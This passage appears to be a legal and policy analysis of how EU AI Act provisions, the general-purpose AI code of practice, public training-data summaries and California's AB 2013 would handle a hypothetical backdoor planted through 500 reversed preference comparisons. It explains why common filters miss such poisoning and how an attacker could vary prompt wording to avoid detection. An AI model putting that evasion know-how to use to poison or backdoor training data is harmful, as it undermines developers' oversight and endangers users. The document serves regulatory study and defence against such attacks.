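The fifth paragraph of Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* gives in full, deals with attacks. It requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system is used, what it produces or how it performs. Security measures must fit the circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including attempts to manipulate the training data. White & Case mention no change to this article among the July amendments.

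On a narrow reading, the duty does not cover the annotators who reversed the 500 comparisons, because they had logins and an assignment. This reading treats the opening sentence as stating what the developer must achieve and the other two as describing how, so the whole paragraph concerns only unauthorised people. An annotator who works for a supplier may well be a third party, but is still authorised.

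Some legal analysis suggests that the drafters had outsiders in mind. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest that the duty on attacks is milder because developers have less control over unauthorised third parties. That reasoning does not fit annotators, whom the developer or its supplier chose, instructed and paid.

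Another reading starts from the last sentence, which describes an attack on training data without saying who carries it out. Read alone, that sentence covers poisoning by anyone, including the supplier and the developer's own staff. It would be odd for a law to name data poisoning but exclude the people best placed to do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the article as a whole as broad enough to address many forms of adversarial manipulation.

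However, the last sentence concerns technical solutions to "AI specific vulnerabilities". Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the model with hand-written rules would remove it. Vulnerability to poisoned preferences clearly meets this test, because hand-written rules do not learn from preferences. But they also regard AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of the system vulnerabilities in the opening sentence. If they are right, the last sentence adds detail to the opening one and probably shares its limits.

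The duty may still cover the annotators, because they were authorised only to record honest judgements under the developer's instructions. That authority did not extend to reversing labels for some other purpose, just as a bank clerk's access to accounts does not include permission to empty them.

The Act's preamble supports this. Recital 76 describes cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties" and does not mention authorisation. Recitals are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. They also read the article's fourth paragraph as covering unintentional causes and its fifth as covering deliberate ones. Sabotage by an annotator is deliberate, so on their reading it would fall under the fifth.

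AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025), also non-binding, counts internal parties "with inadequate functions" as unauthorised third parties. The phrase most naturally means people who act outside their role, such as an annotator who edits a colleague's labels. It less clearly covers someone who does an assigned job dishonestly. However, in one of the guide's examples, a malicious user alters labels in a biometric system for recording work attendance so that it confuses one employee with another. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions, likewise includes both internal and external attackers.

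The choice of reading matters most for insiders:

| Attacker | Narrow reading | Poisoning sentence stands alone | Permission has limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the supplier | covered | covered | covered |
| Annotator with a login | not covered | covered | covered |
| Supplier's managers | not covered | covered | covered |
| Developer's employee | not covered | covered | only if staff can be third parties |
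| Users who manipulate ratings | probably not covered | covered | probably covered |

The view that permission has limits seems the most convincing, because it is consistent with both the opening sentence and the recital. But the narrow reading is plausible enough for a developer's lawyers to rely on, and the courts are unlikely to settle the question before the duties apply.

### What protection would involve

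Even if Article 15 covers dishonest annotators, the developer only has to take measures against poisoning "where appropriate". Nolte and colleagues explain that the right level of security depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that some acceptable risk may remain. A developer with a few trusted annotators could reasonably do less than one that buys comparisons from a large, changing workforce.

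The paragraph on attacks also mentions only technical solutions, while the one on errors requires organisational measures as well. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether developers must also take organisational measures for security. This omission matters for alignment data because some of the most promising defences against a dishonest annotator are organisational, such as vetting annotators and not letting the same person write the prompts and judge the answers.

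AESIA's guide still recommends organisational measures, such as listing everyone who interacts with the system, giving each person as few permissions as possible, and controlling separately who may add, edit, delete or use training data. These measures would make the example batch harder to produce, because the attackers need both a particular phrase in 500 prompts and control over the labels.

The guide's technical controls look less promising against the 500 reversals:

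- One control removes outliers from the training data, but the poisoned comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues studied did not stand apart.
- Another rejects data that makes the model less accurate. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models stayed just as accurate on ordinary prompts, so an ordinary accuracy test would give no reason to reject the batch.
- For unreliable labels, the guide suggests comparing each record with its nearest neighbours, the records most similar to it. If the method gives the phrase a lot of weight, the poisoned comparisons will be one another's neighbours and will all agree. If it gives more weight to the rest of the application, honest comparisons might outvote them.
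- A technique called STRIP disturbs the inputs and observes how much the results vary. It could expose a strong trigger, because the model would keep giving the same result while the rest of the input changed. It suits systems that sort inputs into categories better than models that write free text.

A developer could follow the guide carefully, satisfy a regulator, and still train on the poisoned comparisons. The guide advises keeping data under version control and recording who changed what, which would at least help the developer investigate if the backdoor was discovered later.

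### Written agreements with suppliers

Articles 10 and 15 place duties on the developer of the high-risk system, not on the company that sold the data. The Act's definition of "operator" includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use a system), importers, distributors and authorised representatives, but not a company acting only as a data supplier.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for use in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the developer needs to comply with the Act. Tools and components released publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

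The article does not name data labelling but probably covers it, because labelling is a service in the ordinary sense and Recital 88 refers to outside parties whose services contribute to model training. A supplier could object that its annotators' work helps to make the system and is not "used or integrated" in it. A company that sells a finished dataset off the shelf would have a stronger objection, because the article does not list data.

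Even where Article 25(4) applies, the agreement only has to contain what the developer needs for its own compliance, so its contents depend on how lawyers read Article 15. If the Article 15 duty covers dishonest annotators, the developer has good reason to demand records of who judged each comparison, an account of how the supplier vets its workers, and notice of any sabotage the supplier discovers. On the narrow reading, the supplier could call most of this unnecessary, and the developer would have to rely on Article 10, which supports asking where the data came from but hardly supports asking for background checks. On either reading, Article 25(4) does not itself require the supplier to look for sabotage or to warn its other customers.

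Official guidance could settle some of this. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission text that includes plans for 2026 guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the AI value chain, meaning the companies that contribute to a system.

### The draft standards

Technical standards may matter more in practice than these arguments. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards for the Act by 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. Two of the planned standards concern the example batch, and work on both has run well past that date.

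The draft standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a clause on data poisoning, with separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it, the five tasks in Article 15. Another part covers tests of resistance to poisoning. The draft counts fine-tuning data as training data. It defines fine-tuning data more broadly than usual, as any data used to adapt an already trained model, so preference data fits the definition.

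The draft is ambiguous about whether it covers attacks by insiders. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker manipulates the model's training data, and does not require the attacker to be unauthorised. Its definition of an attack includes any attempt to alter an asset, and requires a lack of authorisation only for accessing or using one. These definitions would cover a dishonest annotator. But the introduction repeats the phrase "unauthorized third parties" when it describes the level of security the standard is meant to achieve.

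The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, which goes beyond the wording of Article 15. However, the recommended organisational controls are in an annex that is only informative, so a developer could ignore them and still conform to the standard. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may also use another measure instead, provided they justify the choice in their documentation. No technique reliably finds a small number of reversed comparisons, so protection against this kind of poisoning could depend heavily on how strictly regulators examine those justifications.

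The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, began in May 2026. In Germany, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) was open for comment from 15 May to 15 July. In June, CEN-CENELEC's draft was still at the enquiry stage and lacked the harmonised status that gives rise to the presumption of compliance. The planned publication date was 12 January 2027.

The standard on datasets, prEN 18284, corresponds more closely to Article 10. Its abstract, which appears in both DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* and StandICT's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, covers the creation and management of datasets and ways to measure their representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but does not mention poisoning. Reversed labels would count as errors under a measure of correctness, but 500 of them would barely change an average over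 the whole batch. The project began in September 2024, and in August 2026 DIN's project page still listed no published draft.

Dividing the rules this way could leave out checks on the people who produce the labels, unless one of the final texts clearly includes them. The cybersecurity draft expressly does not replace data governance requirements, and the abstract of the dataset standard is about quality.

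### Building on someone else's model

Many companies that make high-risk systems will never handle the preference data. Suppose a small firm builds its recruitment system on a commercial general-purpose model whose developer bought the poisoned batch. The firm cannot inspect the comparisons or find out who judged them.

Article 10 does little to help the firm. If developing a system does not involve training a model, the article's data requirements apply only to the testing data. If the firm only writes instructions for a finished model, it can argue that it falls under this rule. If it fine-tunes the model, it is responsible for the examples it adds but does not gain access to the data from earlier training.

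Article 15 still applies to the firm's system. For the firm, the reversals are now part of a model it bought. Article 15's paragraph on attacks also covers model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". That description fits a firm that trains the model further, but it is an awkward fit for one that uses the model unchanged.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre examined the original proposal in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) and concluded that the security requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it. The firm could therefore compensate for a model it cannot check, for example by having a person review each assessment. However, a reviewer who sees only one favourable assessment at a time might not notice anything wrong. The centre also warned that some high-risk systems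 using emerging AI technologies might be unable to comply.

The firm's knowledge of the model depends on the documentation it receives. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes a flow of information from the model's developer to the companies that build on it, which works only if that documentation is good. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes questions for such companies about how they check the integrity of outside components and what contractual safeguards they have. A large bank might be able to negotiate those safeguards, but a small recruitment firm will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. The small firm's protection then depends largely on how the developer handled its own suppliers, which the Act covers in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

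## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits to checking training data for signs of tampering. The commitment applies only to the most capable models, and the developer decides what the check involves. The AI Act also requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep a confidential technical file on their training data, but they can complete it without mentioning sabotage.

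### The law, the code and the fines

Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models and deals mostly with documentation. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, Article 55 mentions neither poisoning nor training data.

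The code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, spells out these general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, though under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which corresponds to Article 55, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

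The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

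The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

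### Checks that the code only suggests

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) mentions checking or cleaning training data in three places, two of them only as examples.

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information relevant to each systemic risk. It lists eight possible methods, including reviewing training data "for indications of data poisoning or tampering". The measure introduces these methods with "such as" and joins them with "and/or", so a developer that searched the web and read the research literature but never examined its preference data could still comply. The review also fits oddly in this measure, which covers information not tied to a specific model.

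Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations and gives filtering and cleaning training data as one example. The example concerns data that might teach a model undesirable behavior, such as giving a false account of its own reasoning. This filtering could incidentally remove some poisoned records, but the measure doesn't require anyone to look for deliberate poisoning.

### When poisoning undermines a safety measure

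The same list includes fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, so the code treats refusal training as a safety mitigation. The 500 reversals in the example batch weaken that training. Signatories must test whether their mitigations work as planned and how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them. This commitment is firm, and it applies whether or not the saboteur had permission to handle the data.

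The testers would still have to find the phrase. The code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but testers may never type an ordinary remark that they have no reason to try. They would have a better chance if they could see the training data. The code says evaluation teams should receive relevant training data where appropriate, and someone who searched the comparisons for recurring phrases might notice 500 harmful requests with the same wording and verdict.

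A model trained on the batch might also be exempt from outside testing. Signatories can skip independent external evaluations if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which they judge partly from its scores on simple benchmarks. A backdoored model can score as well as its predecessor. The remaining conditions depend on what the developer knows or can reasonably foresee, so poisoning the developer missed would probably not stop the model from qualifying.

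The chapter is also limited to systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. This scope clearly covers a phrase that unlocks help with weapons or cyberattacks, but probably not one that makes a model praise a job applicant, because rigged hiring does not depend on the most advanced capabilities. The small recruitment firm therefore cannot count on these tests to cover the attack that concerns it.

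### The commitment to check for tampering

Only the third passage, in Appendix 4.4, sets a firm requirement. Signatories must protect against insider threats, and one objective is to reduce the risk of sabotage to a model's training and use, which they must do by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The code uses the Act's definition of training data, which includes fine-tuning data and preference data. The sabotage objective is the only one of the 25 security objectives in Appendix 4 that mentions training data. Most of the others protect the model's parameters or the developer's networks.

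The code defines insider threats as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive organisational resources. Its examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The definition depends on access rather than employment, so a supplier's annotators probably qualify as insiders, provided that the developer's prompts and comparisons count as sensitive resources.

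Users who manipulate ratings do not have that kind of access and are unlikely to count as insiders, though a check on the data might still catch their manipulation. The code's treatment of an intruder at the supplier is less clear. Signatories must plan for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. But the network protections in the appendix seem to concern the developer's own systems, so the check on the data might be the only way to detect a break-in at the supplier.

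A developer could object that Appendix 4 belongs to Commitment 6, which has the narrower purpose of addressing systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. An annotator who reverses labels on assigned tasks does not release or steal a model, and arguably does not access anything without permission. If the commitment's purpose limits the appendix, the developer only has to look for tampering by people who should not have had access.

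This resembles the dispute over "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15, but the narrow reading is less convincing here. It would leave most of the insider provisions intact, because employees can steal models, though it would remove most of the content of the objective on sabotage. Under the code, readers should also interpret its commitments in light of their aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

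### Who gets a background check

Another objective in Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters or the systems that control that access. An annotator who compares two answers on a supplier's website sees only text. The annotator's judgements eventually change the parameters, but write access normally means being able to alter the stored files directly. The provision would therefore require vetting for an engineer who could copy the model, but not for the annotators who reversed the 500 comparisons.

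The appendix also calls for training on recognising and reporting insider threats and for periodic tests of personnel integrity, but it does not specify whether either applies to a supplier's workers. Signatories must provide secure channels for third parties to report security issues. An annotator who learned that colleagues had coordinated their answers could use one of these channels, but only if the annotator knew that it existed and which developer the work was for.

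### What would count as a check

The code does not require a particular detection method, a minimum share of the data to examine, an alarm threshold, or a record of each batch's result. Two developers could therefore do very different things with the example batch and both call it checking for tampering.

Suppose one developer rechecks a random sample of comparisons, which would probably miss the reversed labels. The other groups the comparisons by the phrases in their prompts and looks for groups in which nearly all the labels are wrong. If honest annotators err at random one time in ten, the chance that any ten given comparisons are all wrong is one in ten billion, so a group of 500 with nearly all its labels wrong would stand out. Real errors are less random, and annotators who honestly favour helpfulness over caution could produce suspicious groups without any sabotage. An attacker could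 also vary the wording of the prompts to avoid forming an obvious group.

The AI Office could argue that the first developer's check is too weak. The code requires security mitigations to be appropriate, which it defines as suitable and necessary for their purpose. According to its preamble, this will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. But the published filters that researchers have tried against poisoned preferences often missed them. There is no settled best practice to compare the check with, so the AI Office would find it hard to fault even a weak one.

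Measure 6.2 also lets a signatory replace the check altogether, for example because of how the signatory is organised, if the alternative achieves the same objective. This flexibility could be useful, because sending the same prompts to annotators at several unconnected suppliers could do more good than an unreliable filter. Stricter passwords would be a poor substitute, because the annotators already have logins.

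Checking training data for tampering is least useful when a model wrote the data. The code's definition of insider threats includes hostile AI models, so its drafters clearly considered sabotage by AI. But as the subliminal learning experiments showed, data from such a model may contain none of the visible signs of tampering that developers following the code would look for.

### What the AI Office learns

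Before a model goes on the market, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a report on it. The report describes the training method and data, the safety and security mitigations, and the reasons for any substitute measure. The code permits only redactions that national security laws require. A developer that replaced the tampering check would therefore have to explain why, and the AI Office could ask for more detail.

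The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer may therefore check for tampering even if its published summary doesn't mention it, and outsiders cannot easily compare how thoroughly signatories examine the data they buy.

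### Weaker models are exempt

A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if anyone can download the parameters of at least one more capable model. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It makes much less sense for poisoning, because a backdoor can harm the people who use the poisoned model even if a better model is available elsewhere.

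The firm commitment to check for tampering does not apply to an exempt model, and neither do the rules on theft. The suggestions in Measures 3.1 and 5.1 still apply, as does the duty to test whether mitigations work. A developer could therefore train a cheaper model that it knows will be inferior to the best downloadable one, skip the check, and still comply with the code. A model that equals the best downloadable one is not exempt.

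Developers that release their models' parameters for download also have to follow the security commitment, but only until the release, which comes after the alignment stages. Any developer may phase in its security measures as a model becomes more capable, but this should make little difference to the protection of alignment data, which is used late in training.

### The confidential technical file

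The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models, including models without systemic risk, to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Models under a free and open-source licence with publicly available parameters are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

Prighter's *Annex XI* lists what the file must contain, including the type and provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the measures for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, "where applicable".

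*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns these requirements into a form that signatories may use. The form clearly covers alignment data, since its sample description of a training process includes a stage that uses a dataset of human preferences.

However, the form requires very little information about any one dataset. The developer ticks boxes for broad kinds of source, such as web crawling, user data or private datasets from third parties, and there is no field for a supplier's name. The developer must also describe its annotation methods and resources, but the recommended length is 300 words to cover all the data used in training, testing and validation. For third-party data, it must explain how it acquired the rights, which is useful in a copyright dispute but irrelevant to sabotage.

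The AI Office also receives the size of the training data to two significant figures. The form's example is 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 1,000 tokens per comparison, the example batch would be less than 0.001% of that total.

The item on unsuitable sources is where a developer would most naturally describe checks for tampering. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data. The list is open-ended, and a poisoned dataset is unsuitable for any honest use, so a developer could reasonably include poisoning. But the item concerns sources, and a supplier that delivers 99,500 ordinary comparisons and 500 planted ones may look like a suitable source. The form also requires a description of methods only "if any", so a developer that has none can say so and still have a complete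 file.

The code requires signatories to protect the quality and integrity of this documentation. That requirement covers changes to the documentation but not to the training data.

A company that builds on the model sees only part of the file:

| Information about the data | AI Office | Company building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad kinds of source | on request | yes |
| Cleaning and processing, in general terms | on request | yes |
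| How the developer obtained and annotated it | on request | no |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | on request | no |

The recruitment firm would therefore learn that its model's developer uses private datasets from third parties, but not how the developer checks them. The firm can ask for more information if it needs it to meet its own duties under the Act, and a signatory must normally reply within 14 days. Once Article 15 applies, the firm could argue that it cannot protect its system against poisoning without knowing whether the developer looked for any. The developer could reply with a short general statement and withhold the rest as a trade secret. The firm could then report this to the AI Office, which, as Mätzler notes, has opened a reporting channel for such companies. Article 53 gives the public no right to see the file, but it requires developers to publish a separate summary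 of training content.

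## The public training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra

Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU. Someone investigating a suspected backdoor could learn from it that OpenAI buys data from outside companies, but not which companies, what they delivered, or whether anyone checked it for sabotage. Most of these gaps exist because the form that developers must fill in hardly covers such things. OpenAI also left out a few requested details.

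### A form for rightsholders

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the mandatory form. The form covers data from every stage of training, and the notice expressly includes alignment and fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't leave out the example batch by arguing that the summary covers only web text.

The notice lists several purposes. The first is to help rightsholders, such as authors and publishers, learn whether a developer used their work. Others concern data protection, companies that build on the model, researchers and competition. The purpose closest to poisoning is to let researchers assess the risks and harms associated with the data.

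The level of detail mostly follows the interests of rightsholders. For scraped text, a large developer must name its crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. It can describe licensed data very briefly, because the rightsholders already know about the licences they signed. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. A supplier's other customers may want to know whether they share a source with a poisoned model, but they can't find out from these entries.

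Developers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. Alignment datasets are rarely that large. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A public dataset the size of the example batch, at 1,000 tokens per comparison, would be 1/3,000 of that size.

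Alignment data can fall under several headings, depending on who made it:

| Kind of alignment data | What the form asks for | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made private dataset | name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | no names, one general sentence |
| Comparisons made by people on commission | a narrative description | two sentences on data from OpenAI "and our vendors" |
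| Conversations with users | the services that collected them | ChatGPT and Codex |
| Answers or judgements from a model | names of general-purpose models on the market, information about others | three earlier OpenAI models, plus unnamed internal and third-party ones |

### Looking for the example batch

Suppose a researcher has found a backdoor in a model trained on the example batch and has only a summary like this one to work from. The batch would probably belong under "other sources", where the form gives human-labelled datasets commissioned by the developer as an example. In its first two sentences under that heading, OpenAI describes creating data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks and gives the example of experienced professionals producing data that represents real knowledge work. Neither sentence mentions preference comparisons or refusals, and the researcher would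 not learn even roughly how many vendors OpenAI has.

If the supplier had sold the batch ready-made, it would come under private datasets from third parties. OpenAI says there that it worked with third parties to access data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts", and that it does so lawfully. The form calls for somewhat more detail, including the nature of the content (such as whether it is personal or machine-generated) and, where applicable, its languages. Those details would still not identify a supplier, but they might help the researcher rule out some datasets.

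Descriptions this general also do not go out of date. OpenAI states that its disclosures apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The Commission expects developers to update a summary when further training makes it outdated, every six months or sooner if the change is significant. But OpenAI could replace all its vendors and the two sentences would still be accurate. A researcher who noticed that the backdoor first appeared in a particular release could not use the summary to see which supplier had started work shortly before.

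In the entry on users, OpenAI says it did not train on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself but did train on interactions with its other products, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. This leaves open an attack through manipulated feedback, though OpenAI does not specify whether the interactions include ratings or only conversations.

The entry on synthetic data is the most useful one for an investigator. It lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources, so anyone who found a backdoor in one of them would know to test GPT-6 Astra for it too. OpenAI also states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. This makes it less likely that the listed models passed hidden traits to it through subliminal learning, which generally failed between different base models in experiments. The entry also covers unnamed third-party models and specialised internal models, some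 of which may share a base with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may use these models to generate examples for instruction following and safety, the data a saboteur would most want to interfere with.

In the last part of the form, on data processing, OpenAI describes how it respects copyright opt-outs and screens for illegal content, with methods that may include keyword rules and classifiers. Such a screen examines the text of an answer, but in the example batch the fault is in the label. Correctly labeled comparisons contain the same kinds of answers with the opposite verdict, so a filter that allows those would also allow the 500 with reversed labels.

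The summary doesn't show whether OpenAI checked for tampering. The obvious place to mention such checks is the optional field for other information about processing, where OpenAI wrote "N/A". This is not evidence that it has no checks, because that field is for information relevant to people's legal rights, not to sabotage. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, which commits it to checking for tampering in its most capable models.

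### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first academic assessment of these documents, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the form into 242 items, scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the items they considered important. The scores feed into a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which reflects how easily people can find, understand and act on the information. One evaluator scored each summary, and a second then went over the result with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people scoring separately.

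In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.90 per cent for transparency and 97.14 per cent for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.30 and 24.54 per cent. It resembled the form, but Microsoft had not labelled it as a public summary.

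Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the assessment's three researchers work, has continued the grading. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the group had found 39 summaries and considered 20 missing, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The group criticised phrases such as "may use", which leave readers unsure whether a developer did something, and found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. OpenAI's later summary for GPT-6 Astra also gives only types of website, so even rightsholders are not getting the information the form promises them.

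By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and another 46 models that apparently lacked one. GPT-6 Astra's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, like OpenAI's other graded summaries. The French developer Pleias has the top grades, A+ for both, for the summaries of its Baguettotron and Monad models.

Apertus is a fair comparison because its summary covers two Instruct models, which have been through alignment training. Blankvoort and colleagues report that its developers filled in every field and marked the parts that did not apply. The graders gave the summary full marks for transparency on public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data. They marked usefulness as not applicable for all of these except public data, which suggests that the developers had little or nothing to declare in the other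 four categories.

Specific disclosures would help a poisoning investigator a good deal. A clear statement that a developer bought no private data rules out a dishonest supplier of such data, and outsiders can download a named public dataset and search it for suspicious phrases. OpenAI's answers rule out none of these sources of poisoning. However, part of the contrast with Apertus comes from how the models were made. A developer that depends on commissioned human judgements has more to hide and more to explain, and Apertus does not show how well such a developer could complete the form.

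The grades also measure how well a developer answered the Commission's questions, none of which is about tampering, so a developer could earn an A+ without checking for poisoned comparisons.

### California's version

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required a similar disclosure since 1 January 2026. The text in FindLaw (2025) calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians, and lists twelve topics. Three of them ask for details that the EU form does not request in the same way:

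- Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, with no exception for private ones whose use is not publicly known. A supplier that sold the example batch is a source in the ordinary sense of the word.
- For labelled data, they must describe the types of labels. An honest answer for the batch would be that annotators marked which of two answers was better.
- They must disclose whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why. If a developer removed records because it suspected sabotage, that would be a reason for cleaning. But it can also answer that it did no cleaning, and the topic does not extend to checks by the supplier.

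This is closer on paper to what an investigator needs, but the disclosures themselves are not. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions data from third-party partners and from "human trainers and researchers", but doesn't name any suppliers or describe any labels. Its description of data cleaning is one sentence about using various techniques to improve performance and accuracy. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) at least separates datasets the company commissioned from those it generated with models, but its entry on sources and owners doesn't identify who produced the commissioned ones.

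Other developers will probably do much the same. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many to base their approach on the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes those disclosures as broad and generalised. California has not settled how much detail is enough. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that enforcement would probably go through the state's general unfair competition law.

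The law may not survive in its present form. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the required disclosures destroy trade secrets and compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and, according to Popular AI, had published no decision by 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force for now. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

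### Should developers name their suppliers?

The best reason to name suppliers is that outsiders could then trace which models used data from a bad one. Suppose three developers bought comparisons from the supplier of the example batch, and one of them finds the 500 reversals and reports them publicly. If all three had named the supplier, researchers could identify the other two models and test them for the phrase. The small recruitment firm described earlier could check whether its model was one of them. Without names, the supplier may be the only company that knows all its customers, and it has strong reasons not to warn them.

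Naming suppliers would do much less to uncover the poisoning. Supporters of AB 2013 point out in Tech Policy Press that the public learned of problems in one training dataset only because outside researchers could look inside it. A supplier's name does not let anyone look inside a private batch. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the law to an ingredient label. The comparison is apt and also shows the law's limits, because a label lists what the manufacturer meant to put in and would not reveal that someone had tampered with the ingredients.

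xAI's objection is commercial. Its complaint, which PPC Land summarises, treats the sources of its datasets as secrets and argues that a rival who learned of an important dataset would immediately acquire it too. That is plausible for a dataset anyone can buy. It is less persuasive for commissioned preference data, since a rival that hired the same supplier would not receive xAI's prompts, its instructions to annotators or the resulting judgements. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that companies find it harder to claim trade secrecy for general information than for the specifics that let a competitor copy them. A supplier's name is more specific than "our vendors", but it reveals little about method.

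The security objection deserves more weight. A saboteur could use a published list to decide where to apply for work or which company to break into, and a supplier that appeared in several developers' summaries would be an especially attractive target. But secrecy protects suppliers less than it might seem, because they have to recruit annotators, who may work out who the customer is. Partial secrecy hinders investigators more than attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one link between a supplier and a developer, while people tracing a poisoned batch need all of them.

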